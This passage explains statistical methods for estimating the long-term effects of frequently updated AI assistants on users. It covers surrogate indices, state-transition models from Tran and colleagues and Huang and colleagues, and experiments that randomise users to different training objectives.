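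Keeping a metric out of training protects it only partly. Repeatedly choosing versions by that metric also optimises for it, and training on another signal can change what the metric means. A good metric to hold out is one that a pleasing manner can't easily improve, such as an expert's check of the facts in a random sample of answers.

### When versions change faster than outcomes arrive

Meta released a new model for its AI characters about once a month, and Cursor could retrain Composer every five hours. At these rates, a three-month outcome reflects many versions, and a holdout compares an old version with a series of later ones.

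A surrogate index can't project the long-term effect of one version from a short test, because it in effect assumes that the treatment stops once the company has recorded the proxies, as Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023) show in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are active in any given week. Under the current version, 90% of active users stay active the next week and 10% of inactive users return, so the active share stays at 50%. A new version raises the 90% to 92%. After one week, 51% of its users are active. Because users keep the new version, this 1-point gain grows to 5 points by week 12. An index learned on the old version predicts that the gain will instead shrink to 0.1 points by then, because it applies the old rates after the first week.

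Tran and colleagues' method learns how people move between such states in each arm, then projects those movements forward. Let *s* be a user's state this week, *s′* the state next week and *a* the version. The long-term value of being in state *s* with version *a* is

$$q(s,a) = E[Y_{\text{week}} \mid s,a] + \gamma\,E[q(s',a) \mid s,a],$$

where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later weeks less weight. The effect of adopting the new version permanently is (1 − γ) times the average of *q*(*s*, 1) − *q*(*s*, 0) over users' starting states. The factor 1 − γ turns the total into a weekly average. Like AIPW, the full method adds a correction for errors in the fitted values.

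The method can also estimate the effect of a version that users have for only a limited time. In the example, the gain is 3 points after four weeks. If a replacement version then restores the old rates, about half a point of that gain remains at week 12.

This method avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires two others. The recorded state has to contain everything about the user's past that affects the future, and the difference between the versions has to stay the same after the test as it was during it. In a simulation by Tran and colleagues, leaving out an important part of the state caused severe bias. They tested the method only on two simulated datasets. One imitated a video subscription service, and the other imitated the treatment of sepsis.

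Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI assistant. A user who hasn't yet noticed that an answer was wrong looks the same in the logs as one who got a right answer, but may be more likely to leave later. Reactions can also change with experience, as in the four-week British trial, where the warm chatbots lost most of their early lead in engagement ratings.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, developed a related method for changes that stay in place after launch. They report that it outperformed existing methods in two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. These experiments are stronger evidence than a simulation, but Tran and colleagues point out that the method assumes linear relations between successive states and between states and outcomes.

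A company could also test the training objective instead of individual versions, by randomly assigning users to one of two groups for six months. Every month, both groups would get a new model, but only one group's models would be trained on user ratings. By the end, the company would have three-month outcomes for each objective, even though no single version had lasted that long. Meta's Love-reaction test was a short experiment of this kind, since its three versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted reactions. Meta could extend it by keeping users on the same weight through several releases and measuring retention.

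Sigerson and colleagues describe experiments with evolving treatments similarly. A user's outcome in week $t$, $Y_t(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots, Z_t)$, depends on the whole sequence of treatments so far. The experiment compares one sequence with another, so it shows which sequence is better but not which release caused the difference. Separating the contributions of individual releases remains an open problem.

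The main drawback is having to train and run two series of models at once. The models trained on ratings should also learn only from their own group's users, because otherwise each group's behaviour would influence the other's models. Sigerson and colleagues warn that separating data this way can make the experiment differ from what happens after launch. For instance, a model trained on half of the users' ratings may be worse than one trained on all of them.

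Two training runs with the same objective can also produce models of different quality, and adding users to the experiment doesn't reduce this source of error. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1 point of benefit and the company trains one model per objective, training alone gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of 1.4 points, almost as large as a two-point effect. Averaging over six monthly models reduces this to about 0.6 points, provided the company trains each model afresh. If each model builds on the previous one, chance variation in an early run can affect all the later ones, and the company would need several independent series of models for each objective.
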